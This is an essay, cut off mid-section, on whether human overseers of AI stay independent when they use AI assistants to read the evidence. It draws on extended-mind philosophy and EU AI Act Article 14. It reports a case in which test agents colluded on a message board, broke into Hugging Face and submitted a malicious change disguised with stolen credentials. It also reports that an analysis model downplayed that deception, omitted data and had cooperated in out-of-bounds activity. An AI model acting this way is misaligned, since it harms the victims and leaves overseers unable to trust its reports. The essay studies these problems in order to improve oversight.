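# Whether human overseers stay separate from the AI they oversee when they think with AI tools

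## The question and the argument behind it

Human overseers of artificial intelligence watch what an AI system does, judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, and can correct or stop it. They include evaluators at testing organisations, auditors, regulators, and staff at the companies that build or use the systems. AI systems now produce far more evidence about their own behaviour than these people can read, and some overseers have begun to use other AI tools to read, sort and judge it for them. According to the extended-mind thesis in the philosophy of mind, a person's thinking can include the tools she thinks with. If that is right, an overseer who thinks with an AI tool may share a part with the system she is meant to check, and it is no longer obvious that anyone independent is doing the checking.

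Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by running commands and using software, whereas a chatbot only answers) to maintain its customer database. The agent may read every record and edit contact details, but it may not touch payment data or use staff passwords. An evaluator has to judge whether it kept to these permissions over the past month. The logs cover 4,000 sessions, some of them hundreds of pages long, so she asks an AI assistant to summarise them and flag possible breaches. The assistant returns a ten-page summary and 31 flagged sessions. She reads the 31, decides that three contain minor breaches, and signs a finding that the agent otherwise stayed within its permissions.

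The evaluator is the *overseer*, the database agent under review is the *target*, and the AI tool that reads the logs for her is the *assistant*. The assistant may or may not run on the same underlying model as the target. Her finding depends partly on 31 sessions she read herself, though she read them only because the assistant picked them out. She believes the other 3,969 were clean because the assistant didn't flag them.

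### What oversight requires, and what the law requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce, to a sufficient degree, the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job, so a bystander who happens to spot an error is not an overseer.

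Their framework has a task layer, where the AI system does its work, and an oversight layer, from which people monitor that work and step in. In their hospital example, the task layer contains a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans and the radiologists who use it, while the oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses. The definition says oversight "may be technologically supported", and the framework lists oversight technology as an optional component, such as an automatic warning when some measure goes out of bounds. The definition therefore allows the evaluator to give her logs to an assistant. But it sets no condition on where the supporting technology comes from, so it would permit the same model to be in both layers.

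The most prominent legal version of the duty is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes uses such as hiring and remote biometric identification. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, places the first obligation on design. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who get the job must then be in a position to:

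- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output by reflex;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decline to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt.

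The article does not require the overseer to be independent, and the word does not appear in it. It requires that people be able to ensure the system is "effectively overseen". Its closest rule on separateness is paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification. A deployer (the organisation using the system) may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, except where EU or national law considers this disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum. "Separately" most naturally means separately from each other, so two officers who each put the match to the same AI assistant would, on the face of it, still comply. The article includes a warning about over-reliance on the high-risk system's output, but none about over-reliance on a second system that reads that output for the overseer. If anything, it treats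 such tools as helpful, since it counts them among the aids to interpretation.

Independence can therefore enter the legal standard only indirectly, if effective oversight turns out to require it. There is a decent case that it does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents generate intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and conclude that putting a human in the loop helps only if she "can independently see into the loop". It is hard to say whether an evaluator who sees the loop through an AI assistant meets that condition.

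Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. Its requirements were due to apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days beforehand. The regulation's recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. The requirements will apply to high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028.

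### Investigators who needed AI to read about AI

A real case already resembles the evaluator's predicament. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 joined the attack.

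OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access to the evidence. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers their six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. (A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word.) A million tokens takes about fifty hours to read, so even if each transcript were only that long, one person reading full-time would need about thirty years to read them all.

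So the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find patterns in the data and pick out a small number of snippets for people to read. These agents often managed nested teams of sub-agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but the snippets made little sense without context, and the agents' reports were long and often buried the important findings. METR wrote that the team "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

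METR reports several problems with the AI agents it used for the analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and said the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR saw no specific evidence that either analysis agent was understating things on purpose, but it could not rule out that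 GPT-5.6 Sol had lied somewhere in its analysis.

METR estimates that an internal OpenAI research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators used as their assistant, powered the other 5% or so. Nothing in the errors shows that this overlap caused them. An unrelated model might have sided with the agents just as readily, and the investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying to protect fellow agents. Still, METR counts Sol's record as a reason for doubt, because Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds.

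METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but also that an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible by hand in the time they had. Without the assistant, the investigators would have understood very little, so it would be unfair to conclude that they should have done without AI.

Hugging Face, as the victim of the intrusion, faced a smaller version of the same problem. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events from the intruder to reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. The agents ran on GLM-5.2, an openly downloadable model from a different developer than the attacking model's. Staff had first tried leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked requests full of real attack code. They did not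 yet know which model had attacked them, so it was more or less an accident that the model they used was unrelated to it.

### Minds and their tools

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what to call the relation between a thinker and a tool like this.

*Extended cognition* is the view that processes outside the body can be part of a person's thinking. Its standard example comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's paper *The Extended Mind* (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in his notebook and goes to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls the address and goes. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory plays for Inga. Inga believed that the museum was on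 53rd Street before she recalled it, so they conclude that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that his belief was stored partly on its pages. In their view, a tool becomes part of someone's thinking only if it meets certain *integration conditions*, such as being readily available and having its contents accepted more or less automatically.

*Embedded cognition* is the main rival. Its defenders agree that Otto's thinking depends heavily on the notebook but deny that the notebook is part of his mind. They say he comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he reads the page.

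*Distributed cognition* changes the unit of study to a whole system of people and artefacts. On this approach, the whole system does some of the thinking, and researchers follow information as it moves through the system. Otto and his notebook would make a very small system, and one could study it without deciding whether the notebook belongs to Otto's mind.

The extended and embedded views disagree about whether a tool can partly *constitute* its user's judgement or only *cause* it. A cause influences the judgement from outside, as a witness does when she convinces a juror, whereas a constituent is part of the judgement itself. Suppose the evaluator concludes that the database agent behaved well. On the embedded view, the assistant's summary caused her conclusion. On the extended view, if the assistant meets the integration conditions, its sifting of the 4,000 sessions was part of her own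 thinking.

Clark applies the idea to today's AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is basic human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" out of biological and non-biological resources, and that seeing this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. That may reassure someone who writes with an AI tool, but it is less reassuring for someone whose job is to check one.

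### The overlap argument

The worry, put as an argument, runs as follows.

1. Oversight is independent only if the overseer is separate from the target.
2. A tool that meets the integration conditions is part of its user's mind.
3. The AI assistants that overseers use meet the integration conditions.
4. The assistant is the target, or part of it.
5. So the overseer and the target overlap, and the oversight is not independent.

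The *overlap argument* is a reconstruction that combines a thesis about minds with a demand about oversight, which usually appear in separate literatures. Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) comes close to it. The paper describes a *hybrid judgement*, one whose content the person could not have formed without the machine's representations. In its example, a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care has gradually come to see danger the way the system does, so the system shapes her judgement even when she overrides it. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious because an overseer can do her job well only if she can assess the system in a way that is "at least partially independent" of it, and hybrid judgement weakens that ability. This gives something like premise 1 and a claim related to premise 2. It falls short of the whole overlap argument because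 their clinician has no separate assistant, and because they use the idea of an integrated cognitive system only in a functional sense, without endorsing stronger claims about a single unified mind.

The argument is valid if "separate" in premise 1 means "not overlapping". Premises 2 and 3 make the assistant a part of the overseer's mind, and premise 4 makes it a part of the target. This holds even when the assistant is the target, because logicians count a thing as a part of itself. Two things overlap when they share a part, so the overseer's mind overlaps with the target and the oversight is not independent. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject a premise or that reading of "separate".

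The argument's reading of "separate" is open to challenge. The derivation requires that the overseer and the target share no parts at all. This is much stricter than the uncontroversial principle that gives premise 1 its appeal, that people such as accountants should not audit their own work. Suppose an evaluator relies on a pocket calculator as unthinkingly as Otto relies on his notebook, and the target sends its sums to the same calculator. The two now overlap, but nobody would reject her findings for that reason. Some shared parts undermine a check and others don't, and the argument as it stands doesn't distinguish them.

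Premise 2 is the extended-mind thesis, or at least the part of it that matters here, and a defender of embedded cognition will deny it.

Premise 3 is a claim about how overseers behave, and the evidence is mixed. Mitchell and colleagues describe people who supervise AI agents and end up approving one request after another without paying close attention, which does look like near-automatic acceptance. The METR investigators also deferred to their analysis agents, but they described them as "often-unreliable" and looked for their mistakes, whereas Otto does not distrust his notebook. Deferring only for lack of time may well not meet the integration conditions, in which case the argument applies least to the most wary overseers. The evaluator might therefore try to keep the assistant separate by treating its output as *testimony*, another party's word on what the logs contain, or as *advice*,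 which she weighs before making her own decision. Either attitude would seem to make the assistant separate from her again, but it is less clear whether it really does, since neither helps her read 3,969 unflagged sessions.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the case. As far as anyone knows, it was false of Hugging Face's investigation. It was partly true of METR's if running on the same model is enough, but that is a big assumption, because the copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that read the transcripts was not the copy that had taken part in the attack.

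Overseers would still have a practical reason for concern if one premise of the argument failed. Even if the embedded view is right and the METR investigators' minds ended at their skulls, the analysis agent would still have left the data out of the figure, and the investigators would still not have noticed. The damage came from *error dependence*, the degree to which an overseer tends to fail on the same cases as the target or the assistant, and this explanation doesn't depend on where minds stop.

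The extended view may add a concern about checking. A person who takes a witness's word can compare it with other things she knows, using her own judgment. If an AI assistant is part of how she judges, she would be checking the assistant partly with the assistant itself. This matters if it makes her less able to catch the assistant's errors. Otherwise, whether the assistant causes her judgment or partly constitutes it changes little beyond how we describe her situation.

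### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 5 as it stands is about one overseer and one target, and people could take two quite different morals from it.

The *weak conclusion* is that an overseer who relies on such an assistant is less independent than she would otherwise be. How much less depends on how much of the evidence reaches her only through the assistant, how closely the assistant resembles the target, and what else she has to go on. She can respond by choosing an assistant from another developer, reading a random sample of unflagged sessions herself, or asking a colleague with no stake in the first review to repeat it. Baum and Laux take a similar view of cases where the same person both runs a process and oversees it. They treat the tension between the two roles as a design problem, and recommend adding a structurally independent overseer at another level or building systems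 that show where decisions disagree with outside benchmarks. They do not claim that either remedy removes the tension.

The *strong conclusion* is that independent human oversight of AI is an incoherent idea, so no arrangement of people and tools could count as it. If this were true, a law requiring independent overseers would be as impossible to satisfy as one requiring married bachelors, and the right response would be to drop the requirement.

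The five steps do not support the strong conclusion. Premises 3 and 4 are about the tools that overseers happen to use and the models those tools run on. Such facts can show that independent oversight is rare, or even that nobody currently provides it, but they cannot show that the idea makes no sense. An evaluator who prints the logs of one short session and reviews them in pencil is separate from the database agent she is evaluating, because even if the pencil and paper are part of her mind, they are not part of the agent.

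To reach the strong conclusion, a defender would have to replace those premises with a claim that holds for every possible overseer. One candidate is that minds have no definite boundaries, so "separate" never has a settled meaning when applied to thinkers. Another starts from distributed cognition. If the overseer, the assistant and the target are all parts of one thinking system, perhaps nobody is left outside to do the overseeing. Both claims go well beyond the story of Otto. Clark and Chalmers needed the notebook to belong to Otto in particular, which implies that minds have boundaries, though unexpected ones. The second claim also assumes that a check has to come from outside the system it checks, and the example of the evaluator's pencilled pages doesn't help decide whether that is true.

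## When a tool counts as part of someone's mind

Premises 2 and 3 of the overlap argument need a rule that separates the tools a person merely uses from the tools she thinks with. Philosophers wrote most of the candidate rules with notebooks and calculators in mind. An AI assistant that reads thousands of logs and writes a report is a different sort of tool, and it counts as part of its user's mind under some of the rules but not others.

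### From Tetris to Otto

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can work out whether a shape will fit by rotating it in her imagination or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter-turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not just to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant seems to take part in her thinking. The button does the same job, and they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside her skull.

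The general rule, called the *parity principle*, is that if some part of the world does a job during a task, and we would readily call that job part of the thinking if it happened in someone's head, then it is part of the thinking wherever it happens. Clark's later wording, which Michael Wheeler quotes, adds "for that time". On this wording, the assistant could be part of the evaluator's mind only while she is working on the logs, but that is the period the overlap argument is about.

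The parity principle does not easily settle whether the assistant is part of the evaluator's mind. Suppose a region of her own brain went through all 4,000 sessions while she slept, and she woke with a strong feeling that 31 of them were suspicious. Most people would call that unconscious thinking. Now suppose a company's implant did the reading and presented her with ten pages of prose at breakfast. Many people would say that something separate from her had done the thinking. Both processes happen inside her head, so the principle applies equally to each, and the difference must come from something else. The principle rules out appeals to location, but it does not explain what makes a process hers.

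The integration conditions are meant to fill that gap, and they come from Clark and Chalmers's example of Otto and his notebook. In a reply to Clark and Chalmers, Brie Gertler separates their argument into two parts. One concerns processing, such as the sums a calculator does for someone who always has it clipped to her. The other, more contentious part concerns particular beliefs, such as Otto's belief about 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make the notebook a clear case of extended belief. Otto rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They consider the first three crucial but are unsure about past endorsement, since a person might acquire a belief without ever consciously endorsing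 it.

Clark later condensed the list into three conditions, often known as "trust and glue":

1. The resource is reliably available, and the person typically uses it.
2. She endorses what she gets from it more or less automatically. She doesn't usually scrutinise it, and she trusts it about as much as a clear memory.
3. She can easily get at the information in it when she needs it.

According to a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology*, the philosophers Carter and Kallestrup would add that someone must have endorsed the resource as reliable, and done so in a reliable and non-circular way.

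Clark and Chalmers think that the fewer of these features a case has, the less clearly it counts as belief, and they accept that some cases in the middle may have no definite answer. This weakens the overlap argument a little, because premise 2 reads as if a tool either passes or fails.

### Tests that do not start from memory

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) describes a second wave of theorists who stopped requiring outside resources to work as the brain does and looked instead at how the brain and those resources complement each other.

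One test that fits this approach is whether the person and the tool continuously influence each other. Clark and Chalmers already describe the two as forming a single system when each affects the other and they jointly govern what the person does. Some later writers, including Orestis Palermos, rely mainly on this test. A philosopher who drafts a paragraph, reads it, changes her mind and redrafts it passes the test, because she and the page keep affecting each other. Looking up a train in a timetable fails it, because nothing the traveller does changes the timetable.

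Richard Heersmink replaced the single test with a set of dimensions along which a tool can be more or less integrated. In Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's summary, these include durability, reliability, trust, information flow between person and tool, how far the tool is tailored to the person, how far using it transforms the way she thinks, and two kinds of transparency. A tool is phenomenologically transparent if it drops out of her attention while she uses it, as a cane does for an experienced blind walker. It is informationally transparent if she can easily make sense of the information it gives her. A tool can do well on some dimensions and badly on others, and on this approach no particular score makes it part of the mind.

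A third test, *mutual manipulability*, comes from the philosophy of biology, where Carl Craver used it to decide which things are components of a mechanism. Interfering with a component must change how the whole performs, and changing what the whole is doing must change the component. A heart valve passes, because damaging it disturbs the circulation, and making the person run makes the valve work harder. Loud drilling outside the evaluator's window fails as a part of her reading, because it disturbs her reading but goes on in the same way whether she reads or not.

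### Objections to premise 2

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa accuse defenders of extended cognition of confusing coupling with constitution. A process can depend on something, and interact with it constantly, without having it as a part. Kidneys can filter blood only because the heart pumps it to them, but the heart doesn't filter it. They argue that Otto's brain may likewise be closely coupled to the notebook while all the thinking goes on in the brain.

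Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, raises a similar objection to arguments that treat something as part of a thing because we need to know about it to understand that thing. A historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing a good deal about the German economy of the 1920s, but that doesn't make the economy part of the invasion.

Defenders can reply that they never claimed that any coupling would do. The integration conditions are meant to pick out the few couplings that matter, and the drilling outside the window meets none of them. This is a fair answer to the charge of a simple fallacy, but it doesn't show that a tool that meets the conditions is part of someone's mind. Adams and Aizawa think a process counts as cognitive because of the kind of process it is, and one mark they propose is that it involves representations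 with a meaning of their own. The ink in Otto's notebook means "53rd Street" only because people use those marks that way, so its meaning is borrowed. A defender can point out that someone doing long division in her head is certainly thinking, yet the numerals she imagines have meanings that are just as conventional. So thinking can use borrowed meaning, but I know of no agreed answer to whether it can happen in a place where all the meaning is borrowed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify the output of generative AI as borrowed meaning, although they note that the system, unlike a road sign, can produce new signs. If they and Adams and Aizawa are right, premise 2 is false of every assistant that overseers now use.

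Rupert's main alternative is the embedded view. One of his examples is a man who wants to speak to his best friend in a room where nothing else is alive. The man doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room because he can just look for signs of life. The absence of other living things makes his task much easier without becoming part of his thinking. Since the embedded view can explain such cases and keeps the ordinary idea of a thinker, Rupert argues that we should prefer it unless the extended view explains more. He concludes that the extended view doesn't explain more.

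To explain Otto's walk without counting his notebook as part of his mind, we have to say that he wanted to see the exhibition, believed the address was in the notebook, and found 53rd Street written there. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many". The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, so mentioning it every time is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

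That may be right about Otto, but it is a poor account of the evaluator. Anyone who reviews her finding will want to know that an assistant chose the 31 sessions, which model it ran on and what instructions she gave it, because a different assistant might have chosen different sessions. Mentioning the tool is therefore the most useful step in explaining what she did, even though it is redundant in explaining Otto. We would also mention Inga's memory if we doubted it, as a defender could point out, but simplicity no longer favours the extended view once we have reason to mention the tool every time, as we nearly always do in oversight.

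Another of Rupert's objections is that the extended view credits people with beliefs that, by common sense, they do not have. Critics call this *cognitive bloat*. Suppose a man always carries a telephone directory, never makes a call without it and never doubts it. If ready access and automatic trust are enough, he already believes that a stranger on page 212 has a certain number. Requiring past endorsement would avoid this result, because he has never considered the stranger's number. But plenty of Inga's beliefs also formed without her considering them. If defenders require past endorsement for notebooks but not for memories, they give up the parity between the two that supported counting the notebook as part of the mind. If they don't require it, they must count the directory's listings among the man's beliefs.

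The evaluator's assistant makes the problem worse, since it can answer questions about any of the 4,000 sessions. Without a past-endorsement condition, she might already believe whatever it would tell her about session 2,417, before she has thought to ask. It is also unclear what that belief would be. Otto's notebook contains "53rd Street" before he opens it, whereas the assistant composes its answer on request and may word it differently, or reach a different answer, the next time. The sensible response is to give up extended *beliefs* for generative tools and keep extended *processing*. Then the assistant's sifting is part of her thinking while it happens, but she has no beliefs about session 2,417 until she gets an answer. The overlap argument still works after this change, because it requires only a shared part, which can be a belief or a process.

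### A mind may extend without the person

Clark and Chalmers believed that if the mind extends, the self does too. They describe Otto as a coupling of a living body and outside resources. Otherwise, they argue, the self would shrink to a person's conscious states at the moment, which would leave out most of what makes someone the same person from one day to the next.

Lynne Rudder Baker (2009), in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, calls this a false choice. She can accept that Otto and his notebook are both parts of a cognitive system. But Otto is a person, and he doesn't grow to include the other parts of a system he belongs to. Tom, Dick and Harry may also form a cognitive system when they brainstorm together, but nobody concludes that there is now a fourth individual or that Tom has expanded to include Harry. She argues that processing can extend into the world, but the person is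 still the one doing it.

Baker allows that the processes underlying a person's mental states may have artificial parts, as long as these are causally integrated with the person's other internal processes, so she isn't defending the skull as a boundary. Her example is a cochlear implant, which partly makes up its wearer's hearing. The implant works below the level at which a person acts for reasons, whereas a gardener picks up a spade and uses it. The evaluator's assistant looks much more like the spade, since the evaluator decides when to use it, gives it instructions and reads what comes back.

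Olson (2011), in *The Extended Self*, reaches a similar result by asking what thinkers are. He argues that the extended self follows from the extended mind only if a thinking being is literally a bundle of mental states. If Otto is such a bundle, he is wherever his states are, but if he is a living thing that *has* mental states, part of one of those states can lie outside him. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, considers arguments for an extended self based on different accounts of what makes someone the same person over time, and denies that selves can extend. By contrast, Heersmink, in *Varieties of the extended self*, surveys recent work and holds that the boundaries of selves are fluid and shift across bodies, artefacts and social surroundings.

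The dispute matters here because oversight is a role held by people. An employer appoints the evaluator, trains her and can dismiss her, and Article 14 of the AI Act likewise assigns oversight to people. Nobody appoints the combination of an evaluator and her AI assistant. If Baker is right, premises 2, 3 and 4 could all be true and step 5 would still not follow. The assistant would be part of both the overseer's mind and the target, but the overseer herself, as a person, would have no part in common with the target.

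This settles who signs the finding and who is accountable for it, but I doubt that it does much for independence. A judge who has never met the defendant and has no interest in the outcome is entirely separate from the defendant as a person. But if she reads nothing about the case except summaries by the defendant's lawyer, her judgement isn't independent. A defender of the overlap argument can therefore rewrite premise 1 to say that oversight is independent only if the *processes by which the overseer judges* are separate from the target. The rewritten premise is probably closer to what people want from oversight, and it makes the boundaries of persons irrelevant. It doesn't solve the problem of the shared pocket calculator, because arithmetic is also a process by which an overseer judges.

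### The assistant against the conditions

Premise 3 is about actual AI assistants, so the answer depends on how people use them.

The evaluator's assistant meets the availability condition fairly well. She uses it for every large review, and although she doesn't use it at home, Clark and Chalmers allow that a resource may qualify only within a specific domain. But she doesn't control it the way Otto controls his notebook. Its developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and she may not notice. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe new entries if someone had tampered with his notebook. An assistant can also become unavailable when it is needed, as happened when commercial models blocked requests from Hugging Face's staff about the intrusion.

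AI assistants are almost certainly easy enough to access. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their criteria, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", which now describes many office workers. But assistants don't meet the past-endorsement criterion at all, if that criterion is still required. Otto's notebook contains what Otto already accepted, whereas the evaluator uses an assistant because she doesn't yet know what is in the logs.

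How much an overseer and an AI tool influence each other depends on how she works with it. If she sends one instruction and receives ten pages, each has affected the other once. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call this kind of exchange, a complete request followed by a complete reply, conversation. They reserve the term "midtended" cognition for cases in which the AI contributes smaller pieces, down to single words, that become part of how a person makes something she still regards as her own work. In their example, a speaker can't find the right word for a philosopher's prose until a colleague offers "abstruse" and the speaker takes it up as the word she wanted.

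On Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's account, the assistant that reads the logs is closer to a conversation partner, while the autocomplete in the evaluator's word processor may be closer to a part of her. Suppose she types "The agent's access to payment data was" and accepts the software's suggestion, "incidental". She might accept it because it is the word she was looking for, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also mention laziness, trust, and the fear that one's own standards are lower than the machine's. They are writing about making things and do not define judging as that kind of activity, but an audit finding is both a text and a judgement. An audit office that forbids AI summaries of the logs but lets AI finish its auditors' sentences may have banned the tool that is less tightly coupled to their thinking.

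A conversational assistant might still count as part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers thought that one person's beliefs could partly reside in another person, such as a secretary, accountant or collaborator, given enough trust, reliance and access. An assistant would likewise have to gain its user's trust.

Language models cause the most difficulty with trust. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, point out that most users cannot see what data a model learned from or how it arrives at an answer. Yet the answers are fluent and easy to understand, and the exchange can flow so well that the user stops noticing the tool. Some users also treat a chatbot as a "quasi-other", something between an object and a person. Heersmink and colleagues argue that both tendencies can lead users to trust a system more than they should, and that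 users struggle to match their trust to how trustworthy it is. They were writing about ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, which are long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are written just as fluently.

Older theories took smooth use as a sign that a tool had become part of its user's thinking, on the reasoning that a tool which disappears from attention is simply carrying out the user's intentions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that this inference fails for AI. They describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts its user's strokes. The player feels an uninterrupted flow, but the racket is anticipating her movements and making corrections she isn't fully aware of. Similarly, a good summary of 4,000 sessions reads so easily that the evaluator may feel as if she has been through the logs, although the assistant chose which parts to include. So a user's feeling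 that a tool is part of her own thinking is weak evidence that it is.

An AI assistant easily passes the mutual manipulability test for being part of an evaluator's mind, because tampering with the assistant changes her finding, and starting her on a review sets the assistant working. But the same is true of a colleague she sends to the archive, so the test seems to make the colleague part of her mind too. Most people would take that as a reason to want a stricter test.

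### Careful overseers and careless ones

Whether a tool counts as part of an overseer's mind then seems to depend on Clark's second condition, automatic endorsement. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark describes hybrid thinking systems as ones that "fluidly incorporate" outside resources, but part of an overseer's job is to interrupt that fluency. If she checks what the assistant tells her, demands the log lines behind each claim and treats its summary as a draft, she no longer meets the condition. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack probably didn't meet it either.

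The scrutiny problem seems to imply that the more carefully overseers check a tool's output, the less the tool counts as part of their minds. If so, the overlap argument applies only to people who were already overseeing badly, and nobody needs a theory of the mind to see what is wrong with signing off on a report without checking it.

In *What 'Extended Me' knows*, Clark finds a "fundamental tension" in attempts to combine extended minds with the view that knowledge comes from a person's own cognitive skill. The evaluator faces something like this tension. Using a source skillfully usually includes monitoring it, but a tool she monitors isn't working the way her memory does. A defender of extended minds might answer that the monitoring needn't be deliberate. Inga doesn't check her memories, but she would hesitate if she suddenly recalled that the museum was in Ohio. The evaluator may have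 the same sort of background alertness towards her assistant. Even so, it would only alert her to answers that seem odd, and "no breach found" doesn't seem odd.

The scrutiny problem also assumes that an overseer is either careful or careless with all of the assistant's output. The evaluator was careful with only part of it. She read all 31 flagged sessions and overruled the assistant on 28 of them, finding breaches in only three. She accepted the assistant's decision not to flag the other 3,969, more than 99% of the evidence, without checking any of them. Her review could catch false alarms but not missed breaches, which a reviewer should worry about most.

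The simple version misses the overseer who trusts the assistant's reading of the logs completely and directs all of her scrutiny at the target. When she reads in the summary that the agent opened the payment table twelve times, she asks why it needed to, whether its permissions covered that, and whether the company's explanation is plausible, but she never asks whether the count is right. Nobody would call her careless. Astronomers usually treat their telescopes in much the same way, and much of expertise consists in knowing which instruments to stop worrying about. But she endorses the assistant's output automatically, so she meets Clark's condition as fully as the laziest overseer does. The contrast between careful and careless overseers doesn't separate being careful about the target from being careful about the assistant, and only the second keeps the assistant from becoming part of her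 mind. Premise 3 applies more clearly to her than to any other overseer, and being thorough about the target doesn't help her notice this.

Overseers can also drift into this position. Suppose the evaluator starts reading 40 random unflagged sessions in each review. If the assistant had missed 20 breaches, her sample would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time. Otherwise she would find nothing and conclude, reasonably given what she had seen, that the assistant was doing well. After a few clean samples she may stop sampling. Clark's condition only requires endorsement to be "more or less" automatic, so she may well have met it before she stopped.

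Some theorists would drop the endorsement condition, which can reverse the ranking. If the test is continuous two-way influence, the overseer who questions the assistant, changes its instructions and has it redo the analysis is the most closely coupled to it. The overseer who sends a single instruction and signs the result is hardly coupled to it, and it would be more natural to say she has handed over her job than extended her mind. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, have a similar worry that generative AI may replace students' own thinking. On Heersmink's dimensions, both overseers would score somewhere in the middle, the first high on information flow and low on trust, the second the reverse.

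The overlap argument therefore has a problem with or without the endorsement condition. With the condition, premise 3 is true of overseers who take the assistant's word and false of those who check it. Without it, premise 3 may be true of both, but premise 1 becomes much less plausible, because a careful overseer would lose her independence by questioning her assistant so thoroughly, and it would be strange to advise her to ask fewer questions.

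It wouldn't be absurd, though, because Clark's condition is about whether the evaluator accepts the assistant's claims, and she can reject many of them while adopting the categories they come in. Baum and Laux's clinician overrode the warning system but still saw danger in the system's terms. If the assistant sorts the sessions into "routine maintenance", "debugging" and "anomalous access", the evaluator may check every session and move a dozen to a different heading without ever asking whether "debugging" was a good enough reason to open the payment table.

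## When the assistant and the system under review are the same

According to premise 4, the assistant is the target, or part of it. Whether that is true depends on which tool the evaluator chose and what counts as one AI system.

### How close an assistant can be

Here are her options, from the closest to the target to the most distant.

- She reopens a session in which the database agent looked at payment data and asks the agent why it did so.
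- She gives the logs to a fresh copy of the model that powers the agent. METR's investigators were in this position with a small share of the attacking agents.
- She uses a different model from the same developer, as METR's investigators did with the rest.
- She uses a model from another developer, as Hugging Face's staff did.
- She uses ordinary software, such as a script that counts how often each session opened the payment table.

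The list doesn't cover every case. A vendor might sell the database agent with a built-in tool that summarises the agent's logs. That tool is part of the product under review, so premise 4 is true of it even if it runs on another developer's model. The counting script is also closer to the system under review than it looks if the database agent wrote it.

### What counts as one system

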